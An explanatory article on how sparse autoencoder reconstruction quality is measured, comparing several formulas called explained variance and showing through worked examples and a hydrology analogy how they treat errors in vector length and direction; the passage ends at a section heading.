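# Explained variance as a measure of sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and what it misses about vector length

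## What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs, and why its error is normalised

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal vectors of another neural network. It approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a visual texture. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, mentions detecting hallucinations and debugging unexpected behaviour among the hoped-for uses. Researchers have also trained SAEs on image models and, in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on vectors that summarise satellite data.

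Papers on SAEs nearly always report how close the approximation is, because if it is poor, the learned directions describe something other than the network under study. The usual measure is the share of the data's variance that the SAE explains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, list it as one of the two primary ways of evaluating SAEs, along with measuring how much deleting a single feature harms the model. It is a single number, but a reconstructed vector can be wrong in direction, length or both.

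### Vectors with a direction and a length

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one vector per token. An image model does the same for each small patch of a picture. These vectors are called activations, and each is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector for a token to which each layer adds its output. An embedding is a vector that a model outputs to represent a whole text or image. The standard example is CLIP, a model that learns to give images and their captions similar embeddings. These have 512 or 768 coordinates, depending on the version.

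The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Dividing a vector by its norm gives its direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have norms 5 and 10, but both have the direction (0.6, 0.8). Real activations can be far longer. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of statistics about one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, lists an average input norm of 149.

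Work on SAEs generally assumes that concepts correspond to directions, and that a vector's component along a direction measures how strongly that concept is present. On this assumption, doubling a vector doubles the strength of every concept in it without changing their proportions.

### Encoder, sparse code and decoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the basic SAE as two equations:

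z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder, in the first line, subtracts a learned offset b_pre from the input x, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a second offset, and sets every negative number to zero (the ReLU). Its output z is the sparse code, which has one number for each feature, nearly all of them zero. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each active feature's column of W_dec by that feature's number in z, sums the results, and adds b_pre back to give the reconstruction x̂.

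The code has many more entries than the input. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) expanded CLIP's 768 coordinates into 6,144 to 24,576 features. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

Most training recipes hold every decoder column at norm 1. The columns then determine only directions, so apart from the offset, the length of the reconstruction comes from the entries of z. If those entries are too small, x̂ is too short, even when the SAE has picked the right features.

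Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖², small on average over a large collection of vectors. Nothing in that objective favours a code with few active features, so sparsity needs a mechanism of its own:

- An L1 penalty adds the sum of the entries of z, times a constant λ, to the quantity that training minimises. This pushes unneeded entries to zero, but it also pulls down the entries that the reconstruction needs, an effect known as shrinkage.
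- TopK keeps the k largest entries of z for each input and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on their size.
- BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n inputs, so that some inputs can use more features than others. In their tests the number ranged from a single feature to more than 80.

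The L1 penalty is also the reason for the rule about decoder columns. Bussmann and colleagues point out that without this rule, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by enlarging the columns and shrinking z to match. The Gemma Scope SAEs use another mechanism, JumpReLU, which zeroes any entry below a learned threshold and leaves the others unchanged.

### Why raw squared error does not travel

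Suppose that every activation in a model doubles, and that the SAE's two offsets double with them. Every entry of z then doubles, and so does the reconstruction x̂. The error vector x − x̂ also doubles, so its squared norm quadruples, even though the SAE is exactly as good as before relative to the scale of its data.

In real models, scale differs by much more than a factor of two. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports the mean norm of the residual stream at five layers in three open language models. From the first of these layers to the last, the norm grows by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each layer, the norms in GPT-J and Pythia are between 4.8 and 20.1 times those in Llama. Two SAEs with the same relative accuracy could therefore differ in raw squared error by a factor of about 77 between two layers of Llama, and by a factor of about 400 between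 models. The norm grows with depth because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains, the sum gets longer whenever the addition points partly the same way as the existing vector.

The remedy is to compare the SAE with a trivial competitor, one that ignores its input and always outputs the dataset mean μ. Dividing the SAE's mean squared error by the competitor's gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

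FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

Here E is the average over the dataset. The denominator is the variance of the data, summed over all coordinates. Doubling the activations quadruples both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio doesn't change. Gao and colleagues call the same idea normalised mean squared error. The complement, 1 − FVU, is the explained variance ratio (EVR), also called the fraction of variance explained. People use these names for more than one formula, and the formulas can give different values for the same SAE.

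Researchers say they use the ratio to make errors comparable. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main score because the activations kept their original scale, which made the raw error hard to interpret. The SAE scored 0.9978 on test images. *FineScope* (2025) includes a version of FVU in the training loss so that errors at different layers are comparable.

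An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than the constant guess, and above 1 it does worse, so the EVR is negative. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings, where its FVU was 0.22. They then applied the same SAE to a copy of CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. The FVU rose to 1.28 because the embeddings had moved far from those the SAE was trained on. On a model with the averaged weights of the original and fine-tuned models, the FVU was 0.65.

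An FVU of 0.22 means that the squared error is 22% of the variance. The SAE has not necessarily missed 22% of the concepts in the data, because a concept that moves the vector only slightly contributes little to the variance, however important it is to the model's computation.

### What researchers do to the vectors first

SAEs seldom receive activations exactly as the model computed them. Published work prepares the activations in three ways, often in combination, and these affect vector length differently.

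One option is to subtract the dataset mean, which produces centred vectors. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this separately for CLIP's image and text embeddings. Centring by a single mean does not change the FVU if the reconstruction shifts by the same amount, because neither the error nor the distance from the mean changes. It does change the norm, because a centred vector's norm is its distance from the mean, which can differ considerably from the vector's length in the model.

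Another method is to divide the whole dataset by one constant. Lieberum and colleagues chose the constant so that the mean squared norm became 1, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept the practice for the newer Gemma 3 models. They did so because raw norms vary over several orders of magnitude between parts of a model, so the balance between squared error and sparsity penalty would otherwise need fresh tuning at each place. Zaigrajew and colleagues set the average norm to the square root of the number of coordinates, which is about 27.7 for a 768-coordinate embedding. Dividing by a constant preserves the vectors' relative lengths and does not change the FVU.

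The third kind scales each vector separately to unit length. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's own coordinates (not the dataset mean), then divide the result by its norm. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trains a single SAE on activations from many layers, so it uses a similar method that divides by the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. All inputs then have the same length, and the SAE receives none of the information that the original lengths carried. The reconstruction can still be too short, because nothing in the decoder forces x̂ to have norm 1. An FVU computed on these rescaled vectors is not directly comparable with one computed on the model's original activations.

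### Normalisation inside the model

Many neural networks perform a similar rescaling themselves. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the operation now usually called LayerNorm: subtract the mean of a vector's coordinates, divide by their standard deviation, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain and add a learned bias. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square alone:

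RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and g holds the gains. The root mean square is the norm divided by √n, so doubling a vector also doubles its root mean square, and dividing one by the other gives the same result. With gains of 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13).

Naihin and Stambler write in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) that most modern transformers apply RMSNorm to the input of every sublayer. An SAE on the residual stream reads the vector before this step, at its full length, so its training and score depend on a quantity that the next sublayer divides out. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) likewise notes that computation in such models depends far more on the direction of the residual stream than on its scale. Length may still matter, because each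 sublayer adds its output to the unnormalised stream, and the same addition turns a short vector further than a long one. The case is simpler for CLIP embeddings. Morelli and colleagues describe the standard procedure for classifying images with CLIP, which divides each embedding by its norm before any comparison.

### A score of 0.96

If an SAE gets the direction of every vector in a centred set exactly right but makes each one 80% as long as it should be, then x̂ = 0.8x and the error is 0.2x. The squared error is 0.04 times the squared length of x, so the FVU is 0.04 and the EVR is 0.96.

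An explained variance of 0.96 is good by the standards of published work. The SAEs that Naihin and Stambler trained on the language model Qwen3-8B had an explained variance of about 0.77, and the best SAEs in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reached about 0.97 with 16 active features on one of two sets of embeddings. A reader who saw 0.96 in a table would have no reason to suspect that every reconstructed vector was a fifth too short. An SAE that got every length right but rotated every vector by about 11.5 degrees would also score 0.96, and for a model that normalises its inputs that is a different sort of mistake.

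Real SAEs produce vectors that are shorter than their inputs. Neuronpedia lists an average output norm of 138 for the Gemma Scope SAE with an average input norm of 149. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a second measure because, they write, SAEs "primarily struggle with embedding magnitude reconstruction". How much of this error shows up in explained variance depends first on the formula used to calculate it.

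## The formulas reported as explained variance

Papers often report explained variance in one place and define it in another. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on the 1,024-coordinate embeddings of E5, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Explained variance rose from 0.9136 with 4,096 features to 0.9259 with 12,288. The main text says the second figure corresponds to an FVU below 0.08, but the formula is in an appendix. Tripling the size of the SAE improved the score by about 0.012, and two formulas that are both called explained variance can easily differ by more than that on a single reconstruction.

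All the formulas start from the error vectors eₙ = xₙ − x̂ₙ, which contain N × d individual errors for N tokens with d coordinates each. Each formula squares these errors, adds them up, and divides by a similar sum that measures how spread out the data are. The formulas differ in whether they divide before or after averaging, and in what they subtract before squaring.

### Dividing once or dividing for every token

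Pooled FVU adds up the squared errors of all tokens, adds up their squared distances from the mean, and divides once:

pooled FVU = Σₙ ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / Σₙ ‖xₙ − μ‖²

This equals the FVU defined earlier, because the 1/N factors in its two averages cancel. One minus pooled FVU is R², the usual measure of how well a regression fits, extended from single numbers to vectors. The numerator is the reconstruction error that SAE training minimises, along with any sparsity penalty. The denominator depends only on the data, so pooled FVU puts that error on a fixed scale.

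Per-token FVU divides separately for each token and then averages the results:

per-token FVU = (1/N) Σₙ (‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² / ‖xₙ − μ‖²)

Rotating the coordinate axes changes neither score, because rotation leaves every length as it was.

Per-token and pooled FVU are both averages of the same ratio, a token's squared error divided by its squared distance from the mean. Per-token FVU weights all tokens equally, while pooled FVU weights each token by its squared distance from the mean, so a token seven times as far from the mean as another counts 49 times as much.

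For example, the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 7) and (0, −7) have a mean of zero and squared lengths of 1, 1, 49 and 49. Suppose an SAE reconstructs them as roughly (0.29, 0), (−0.29, 0), (0, 6.3) and (0, −6.3), losing most of the length of the first two. The squared errors are then about 0.5, 0.5, 0.49 and 0.49. Pooled FVU is the total squared error divided by the total squared length, which is 1.98/100, or about 0.02. Per-token FVU is the average of each vector's squared error divided by its squared length. These ratios are 0.5, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, so per-token FVU is 0.255. Explained variance is therefore about 0.98 with the pooled formula and 0.745 with the per-token formula.

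The choice between pooled and per-token FVU can also reverse the ranking of two SAEs. A second SAE with squared errors of 0.1, 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5 on the same vectors has a pooled FVU of 0.032, which is worse than the first SAE's 0.02, but a per-token FVU of 0.065, which is better than the first SAE's 0.255.

There is an exact expression for the gap:

pooled FVU − per-token FVU = Cov(w, r) / mean(w)

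The covariance is zero when the SAE's relative error does not tend to rise or fall with distance from the mean, and the two scores then agree. It is negative when the SAE is relatively more accurate on distant tokens, as in the first example, where it is −5.88 and the mean of w is 25. Training on squared error tends to lower the covariance, because a 10% error on a long vector adds far more to the loss than a 10% error on a short one. In some language models, a few tokens have vectors so long that they largely determine pooled FVU.

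Per-token FVU has the opposite weakness. Its denominator is tiny for a token close to the mean, so an ordinary error there produces a very large ratio. If we add two vectors to the first example, each 0.1 from the mean on opposite sides and with a squared error of 0.5, pooled FVU rises from 0.02 to 0.03 and per-token FVU rises from 0.255 to 16.8.

Strictly, only the pooled version is a fraction of variance. The per-token version is an average relative error, which is reasonable to use if every token should count equally.

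### Normalised mean squared error

Gao and colleagues' normalised mean squared error is the same formula as pooled FVU, but they compute it on vectors already rescaled to unit length, so it behaves differently from pooled FVU on raw activations.

Among unit vectors, distance from the mean varies much less. The squared distance of a unit vector x from μ is 1 + ‖μ‖² − 2x·μ, which lies between (1 − ‖μ‖)² and (1 + ‖μ‖)². If the mean has length 0.3, the range is 0.49 to 1.69, and no token can have more than about 3.4 times the weight of another. If the mean is zero, every token has the same weight, and pooled and per-token FVU are identical. The rescaling therefore brings pooled FVU close to per-token FVU whenever the mean is short.

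Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to this measure for SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations with increasing amounts of computation. The curve levels off at 0.09, equivalent to an explained variance of 0.91. That ceiling applies to the rescaled vectors. It could be different for activations at their original lengths, where tokens with longer vectors would count for more.

### What SAELens and SAEBench compute

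Stefan Heimersheim, a research scientist at Apollo Research, warned other researchers about the two definitions after mixing them up in an experiment. He wanted to know whether the high explained variance of SAEs shows that activations are sums of sparse features. He compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which sorts vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group. He ran K-means on two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 512-coordinate activations, and took the SAE scores from Neuronpedia.

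In his first write-up, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched it. He had computed pooled FVU for the clusters, but the published SAE scores were per-token. Once he used the pooled definition for both, clustering explained 72 to 87%, about as much as basic SAEs and less than the better ones. He concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

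According to Heimersheim, two widely used tools used the per-token formula: SAELens, a library for training and evaluating SAEs, and SAEBench, a collection of tests for comparing them. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard evaluation suite. Many researchers report results using whatever formula is built into these tools, without choosing it themselves.

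Heimersheim considered the pooled version the sensible one, and neither he nor his colleague Lucius Bushnaq could think of a natural quantity that the per-token version measures. One commenter thought the per-token version was a bug, because it is not a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be zero or very close to it. A reply also pointed to a line in SAELens that seemed to sum the numerator and denominator separately, which would give pooled FVU. Heimersheim answered that those sums run over the coordinates of each vector, not over tokens. The code then stored one ratio per token and averaged the ratios in a later line. He had the impression that people regarded the two formulas as alternative definitions and neither as a mistake.

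He was in touch with the developers of SAEBench about changing the code to replace the formula or offer both, and he expected to do the same for SAELens. His comments don't record whether either change was made, so interpreting a score from either tool requires checking the version of the code that produced it. The score is per-token if the code divides before averaging over tokens, and pooled if it averages the numerator and denominator before dividing.

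Heimersheim plotted both scores for several SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. The scores were roughly proportional within each layer, but the ratio differed between the two layers. He concluded that either formula works for comparing SAEs, as long as everyone uses the same one.

The proportionality makes sense if the size of an SAE's error has little to do with how far the token lies from the mean. Per-token FVU is then about the mean squared error times the average of 1/w, and pooled FVU is the mean squared error divided by the average of w. Their ratio is

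per-token FVU / pooled FVU ≈ mean(w) × mean(1/w)

The right-hand side depends only on how the activations at that layer are spread around their mean, so it can differ between layers but is the same for every SAE at one layer. It is never below 1, so under this assumption per-token FVU is never the lower of the two. In the four-vector example, where the errors are all about 0.7 long, the formula gives 12.8 and the actual ratio is 12.9.

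Heimersheim's finding covers two layers of one small model and depends on the SAEs making similar kinds of error. The two SAEs whose ranking reversed above made different kinds of error. One was accurate on the long vectors and poor on the short ones, while the other reconstructed the short ones much more accurately. Proportionality within a layer also doesn't help a reader compare scores from different layers or models.

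The same question comes up with crosscoders, which are relatives of SAEs that reconstruct several sets of activations at once, such as those of different layers. A participant in the discussion asked whether to join the vectors from all the layers and compute a single FVU. The advice was to compute one for each layer, because norms and variances may differ greatly between layers, and to average the FVUs only if they are similar. If one layer's vectors are nine times as long as another's and spread out in proportion, the joined score gives the first layer 81 times the weight.

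### Leaving out the mean

Heimersheim's first calculation had another flaw. He had not subtracted the mean in the denominator, so he was dividing by the average squared length of the activations and not by their variance. The competitor in that ratio always outputs zero. It is weaker than one that outputs the mean, because

E‖x‖² = E‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ‖²

If the formula doesn't subtract the mean activation, an SAE gets credit for reproducing the mean, which a constant output could do equally well. With 4,096 clusters, subtracting the mean lowered the explained variance of K-means from 0.889 to 0.857 at layer 3 and from 0.804 to 0.720 at layer 4. A difference of 0.08 between two SAEs would be large, although Heimersheim described the correction as minor compared with the change of definition.

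His figures also show how large the mean is relative to the activations. At layer 4, with either 4,096 or 16,384 clusters, the unexplained share without subtracting the mean is about 0.70 times the share after subtracting it. Both shares have the same numerator, so the squared length of the mean must be about 30% of the average squared length of the activations at that layer. At layer 3 it is about 22%.

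In a related measure, some researchers put the reconstructions into the language model and report how much of its performance they preserve, compared with putting in zeros. Gao and colleagues object to this comparison because zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their largest SAE scored 98.2%, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation.

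### Ratios that depend on the coordinate axes

Heimersheim mentions another version of FVU, which Josh Engels had pointed out to him. It computes a ratio for each coordinate separately and averages the d results:

per-coordinate FVU = (1/d) Σᵢ [ Σₙ (xₙᵢ − x̂ₙᵢ)² / Σₙ (xₙᵢ − μᵢ)² ]

Here xₙᵢ is coordinate i of token n. Every coordinate has the same weight, regardless of its variance. In a model with 768 coordinates, a coordinate with enormous variance can improve the score by at most 1/768, whereas it could dominate pooled FVU. A coordinate that hardly varies has a small denominator, which magnifies any error, as it does for a token near the mean in per-token FVU.

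Equal weighting of coordinates makes the score depend on the choice of axes. In the four-vector example, the first coordinate varies little and has a ratio of 1/2, while the second varies a lot and has a ratio of 0.98/98, or 0.01. The score is their average, 0.255. Rotating the vectors and their reconstructions together by 45 degrees doesn't change how well the SAE works, but it makes each coordinate an even mixture of the old two. Both ratios become 0.99/50, and the score falls to 0.02.

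Using a model does not involve a rotation like this, so the score's dependence on the choice of axes is harmless if individual coordinates are meaningful. The gains in LayerNorm and RMSNorm do act on individual coordinates. But if concepts correspond to directions, which need not line up with any coordinate, a score that depends on the choice of axes is hard to justify.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, use a formula that depends on the axes in a less obvious way. They compare six types of SAE trained on image representations from CLIP and two other models, and a footnote gives their FVU as

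within-vector FVU = (1/N) Σₙ Var(xₙ − x̂ₙ) / Var(xₙ)

The sum runs over data points, so each Var refers to a single vector and can only be the variance across its d coordinates. For a vector v whose coordinates have the average v̄, this is

Var(v) = (1/d) Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

The formula therefore subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates from that vector, whereas the other versions subtract the dataset mean. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), and the formula measures the squared length of what remains. Like per-token FVU, it gives every data point the same weight.

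An error that adds the same amount to every coordinate lies entirely along the removed direction, so it does not affect the score, however large it is. Grandien and colleagues centred and scaled their embeddings as Zaigrajew and colleagues did, which gives an average norm of √768. If an otherwise perfect reconstruction added 1 to each of the 768 coordinates, its error would also have a norm of √768, but its within-vector FVU would be 0.

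Whether such an error matters depends on how the vector is used. LayerNorm would remove the offset, but RMSNorm and the usual comparison of CLIP embeddings would not. A trained SAE is unlikely to make an error this large, because its training objective penalises squared error, but the formula would not detect it if it did.

On centred data with little component along (1, 1, …, 1), within-vector FVU should be close to per-token FVU, because removing one direction out of 768 hardly changes a vector's length. Without centring, the two can differ greatly. Suppose that the mean has a squared length of 4, that every vector differs from it by a perpendicular vector of squared length 1, and that neither the mean nor these differences have a component along (1, 1, …, 1). Always outputting the mean then gives a within-vector FVU of 1/5, which corresponds to an explained variance of 0.8, whereas the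 pooled formula gives 0. Because Grandien and colleagues centred their data first, their figures, which run from 0.06 to 0.14 on CLIP, can be read on the usual scale.

### Taking the variance of the error

The remaining formula looks the most like a textbook definition. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, study SAEs in which a feature's strength carries over from one token to the next and fades at a learned rate. They compute the fraction of variance explained as one minus

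error-variance ratio = Σᵢ Var(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ) / Σᵢ Var(xᵢ)

Here i stands for a coordinate, and each variance runs over all the tokens. The denominator is the same as in pooled FVU, apart from the factor of N that cancels. The numerator differs because taking a variance subtracts the mean, so the average error vector ē drops out:

error-variance ratio = pooled FVU − ‖ē‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

The ratio weights tokens by their squared distance from the mean, as pooled FVU does, and it doesn't change when the axes are rotated. It is never higher than pooled FVU. If the SAE makes the same error on every token, the ratio is 0, however large the error is.

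The two measures can give very different scores on the four vectors. Suppose that an SAE outputs each vector plus the same offset of length 5. The squared error is 25 for every token, and the average squared distance from the mean is also 25, so pooled FVU is 1, the same as for the constant guess. But the error doesn't vary between tokens, so the error-variance ratio is 0 and the explained variance is 1, the maximum.

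Pooled FVU is the right choice for reporting how close x̂ comes to x, because it includes the constant error, which the network receives as part of the reconstruction. There is a case for ignoring that error, since anyone can remove it by subtracting ē from every reconstruction. The ratio measures how well the SAE captures the differences between tokens after that correction.

On data like the training data, the two scores should nearly agree. An SAE with both an encoder offset and a decoder offset can remove any constant error by adjusting the decoder offset, which lowers the squared error it is trained to minimize. The scores can differ on other data or on an altered model, such as the fine-tuned CLIP to which Morelli and colleagues applied their SAE. If fine-tuning moved all the embeddings in roughly the same direction by the same amount, and the SAE's reconstructions did not move with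 them, the error-variance ratio would not have included that part of the error.

Luo and colleagues found an explained variance of 0.94 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M and 0.73 for one on Gemma-2-2B. They also use a second ratio, written as an R², which measures the fraction of an SAE's remaining error that disappears when the features of an earlier token help to reconstruct the current one. Its denominator is the original SAE's error rather than the variance around the dataset mean. For the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia, using the token immediately before removed 0.89% of the error. Since that error was only about 6% of the variance, the improvement was roughly 0.05% of the variance.

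### The same vectors under all five formulas

The table applies each formula to the four vectors. The first column of numbers uses the original reconstructions, with squared errors of 0.5, 0.5, 0.49 and 0.49. The second uses the same vectors and reconstructions, rotated by 45 degrees. The third uses perfect reconstructions with 3.54 added to both coordinates, which makes a constant error of length 5.

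| Formula | Original axes | Rotated axes | Constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled FVU | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Per-token FVU | 0.255 | 0.255 | 12.8 |
| Per-coordinate FVU | 0.255 | 0.02 | 12.8 |
| Within-vector FVU | 0.255 | undefined | 0 |
| Error-variance ratio | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

Within-vector FVU becomes undefined because the rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). The two coordinates are then equal, so their variance is zero and the formula divides by zero. With only two coordinates, (1, 1) is one of two independent directions, so the example exaggerates a problem that would rarely arise with 768 coordinates. Having only two coordinates also explains why three of the formulas agree in the first column. Each vector lies along an axis, so averaging over tokens happens to give the same result as averaging over coordinates.

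The formulas differ most on the constant error, where the explained variance of the same reconstruction is 1, 0 or −11.8 depending on the formula. They give identical results when the error in length is uniform. For the SAE that made every centred vector a fifth too short, all five formulas give an unexplained fraction of 0.04, because the error is the same fraction of the original in every token and every coordinate.

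## How an error in length enters the score

Making every centred vector a fifth too short lowers the score by 0.04 under all five formulas, but only if the reconstructions point in exactly the right direction. Real reconstructions are usually wrong in both direction and length, and the two errors interact. The law of cosines shows how they interact for a single vector.

### One vector

Take an activation x and its reconstruction x̂, both with the dataset mean already subtracted. Let s be the length of x̂ divided by the length of x, and let θ be the angle between them. The two vectors and the error x − x̂ form a triangle, so

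‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x̂‖² − 2 ‖x‖ ‖x̂‖ cos θ

Dividing by ‖x‖² gives the relative squared error, which is the quantity that per-token FVU averages over tokens:

relative squared error = 1 + s² − 2s cos θ

Because 1 equals sin²θ + cos²θ, the right-hand side contains a perfect square:

relative squared error = sin²θ + (s − cos θ)²

The first term is the error in direction. Changing the length of x̂ moves it along a ray from the mean, but cannot bring it closer to x than sin θ times the length of x. The point on the ray nearest to x lies cos θ times the length of x from the mean, and the second term is the squared distance from x̂ to that point.

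For example, suppose x is (10, 0) and x̂ is (4, 3). The reconstruction has length 5, so s is 0.5, and the cosine is 0.8. The direction term is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and the second term is (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09, for a total of 0.45. The error x − x̂ is (6, −3), and its squared length divided by that of x is also 45/100 = 0.45.

### What a length error costs

The table gives the relative squared error for several length ratios s (rows) and cosines (columns).

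| Length ratio | Cosine 1 | Cosine 0.98 | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.072 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.088 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

When the direction is right, the error is (1 − s)², where s is the reconstruction's length divided by the original's. A reconstruction that is 10% too short therefore has an error of 0.01, compared with 0.04 for one that is 20% too short. Even an SAE that halved every centred vector would have an explained variance of 0.75, close to the 0.77 of the SAEs that Naihin and Stambler trained on Qwen3-8B.

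Because errors are squared, small ones lower the score very little, whether they are in direction or length. Rotating a vector by about 5.7 degrees without changing its length lowers the score by 0.01, the same as shortening it by 10%, because both move the tip of the vector by the same distance. Squared error depends only on that distance, so the score does not reflect whether the network under study responds more strongly to a change in direction or in length.

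### Why the best length is too short

In the first two columns of the table, the error is lowest at full length. In the column for cosine 0.9 it is lowest at 90% of full length, and in the column for cosine 0.8 it is lowest at 80%. This follows from the identity, because for a fixed angle the error is smallest when s equals cos θ. At a cosine of 0.9, a reconstruction with 90% of the true length has an error of 0.19. Restoring its full length without changing its direction raises the error to 0.20.

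Restoring the full length adds (1 − cos θ)² to the error, which is negligible at small angles but grows quickly as the angle widens. At a cosine of 0.5, a full-length reconstruction has an error of 1, no better than predicting the dataset mean, while a half-length one has an error of 0.75. In general, a reconstruction does better than the mean only if s is less than twice the cosine.

A second way of grouping the terms shows why shortening helps:

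relative squared error = (1 − s)² + 2s (1 − cos θ)

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), a paper on neural networks that predict a single number, proves the equivalent formula for the mean squared error of such predictions. In the reconstruction formula, the first term measures the error in length and the second measures the error in direction. The second term contains a factor of s, so the same error in direction adds a smaller penalty when the reconstruction is shorter. At a cosine of 0.9, shortening a full-length reconstruction by 10% adds 0.01 to the first term and subtracts 0.02 from the second.

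The two groupings always have the same total, but they attribute different amounts of it to length. For the reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9 and 90% of the true length, the length term is 0 in one grouping and 0.01 in the other. How much of an error is due to length therefore depends on whether we measure from the true length or from the best length for that angle.

Hydrologists have met the same problem in models of river flow. Their usual score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the observed flow, so it is the explained variance of a single series of numbers. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) showed that when the simulated flow has the right average, the score depends only on the correlation between the simulated and observed flows, which corresponds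 to cos θ, and the ratio of their standard deviations, which corresponds to s. For a given correlation, the score is highest when this ratio equals the correlation. Since the correlation is always below 1 in practice, fitting a model to this score tends to produce simulated flow that varies too little.

One model they fitted this way, for the Pitten River in Austria, had a correlation of 0.86 and a ratio of 0.90. For each additional cubic metre per second of observed flow, the simulated flow rose by only 0.77 on average. A model like this tends to underestimate floods, but raising the ratio to 1 at the same correlation would lower the score from about 0.74 to 0.72, ignoring any error in the average flow.

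The issue came up for SAEs in 2024, in the online discussion of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024). Sam Marks pointed out that if two vectors have the same length but differ in direction, shrinking either one brings it closer to the other. He wondered whether the usual measures of shrinkage were therefore picking up something real. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that this effect was why the team had defined the relative reconstruction bias instead of simply comparing average squared norms. Both accepted that an SAE can produce short vectors without any sparsity penalty pulling its features down.

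### Different failures with the same score

An FVU of 0.04 can come from reconstructions that point in the right direction but are a fifth too short or too long, from ones with the right length and a cosine of 0.98 with the input, or from a continuous range of mixtures of the two errors. If the input x has length 1, every reconstruction with this score has its tip on a sphere of radius 0.2 around the tip of x, and the score doesn't show where on the sphere it is.

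The sphere limits how wrong the length and the direction can be. The shortest and longest reconstructions on it have perfect direction, and the largest error in direction occurs where a line from the mean just touches the sphere.

| Relative squared error | Shortest possible | Longest possible | Widest possible angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 110% | 5.7° |
| 0.04 | 80% | 120% | 11.5° |
| 0.10 | 68% | 132% | 18.4° |
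| 0.20 | 55% | 145% | 26.6° |

These limits are loose at the scores SAEs typically reach. A single vector can lose almost half its length in reconstruction and still have an explained variance of 0.8.

Some points on the sphere are more likely than others. If the error were random noise unrelated to x, it would be almost perpendicular to x in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and adding it would make the reconstruction slightly too long. Training on squared error has the opposite effect, because it pushes the length towards the value that minimizes this error, which is below the true length.

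Gupta and colleagues found that the ambiguity occurs in practice in hydrology. They ran a simple model of the Leaf River in Mississippi with random settings, using 11 years of daily data, and the results covered a large part of the possible combinations of correlation and variability. Two settings with the same score could therefore have quite different errors. The researchers proposed judging correlation, variability and average flow as separate criteria, each with an ideal value of 1.

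### From one vector to a dataset

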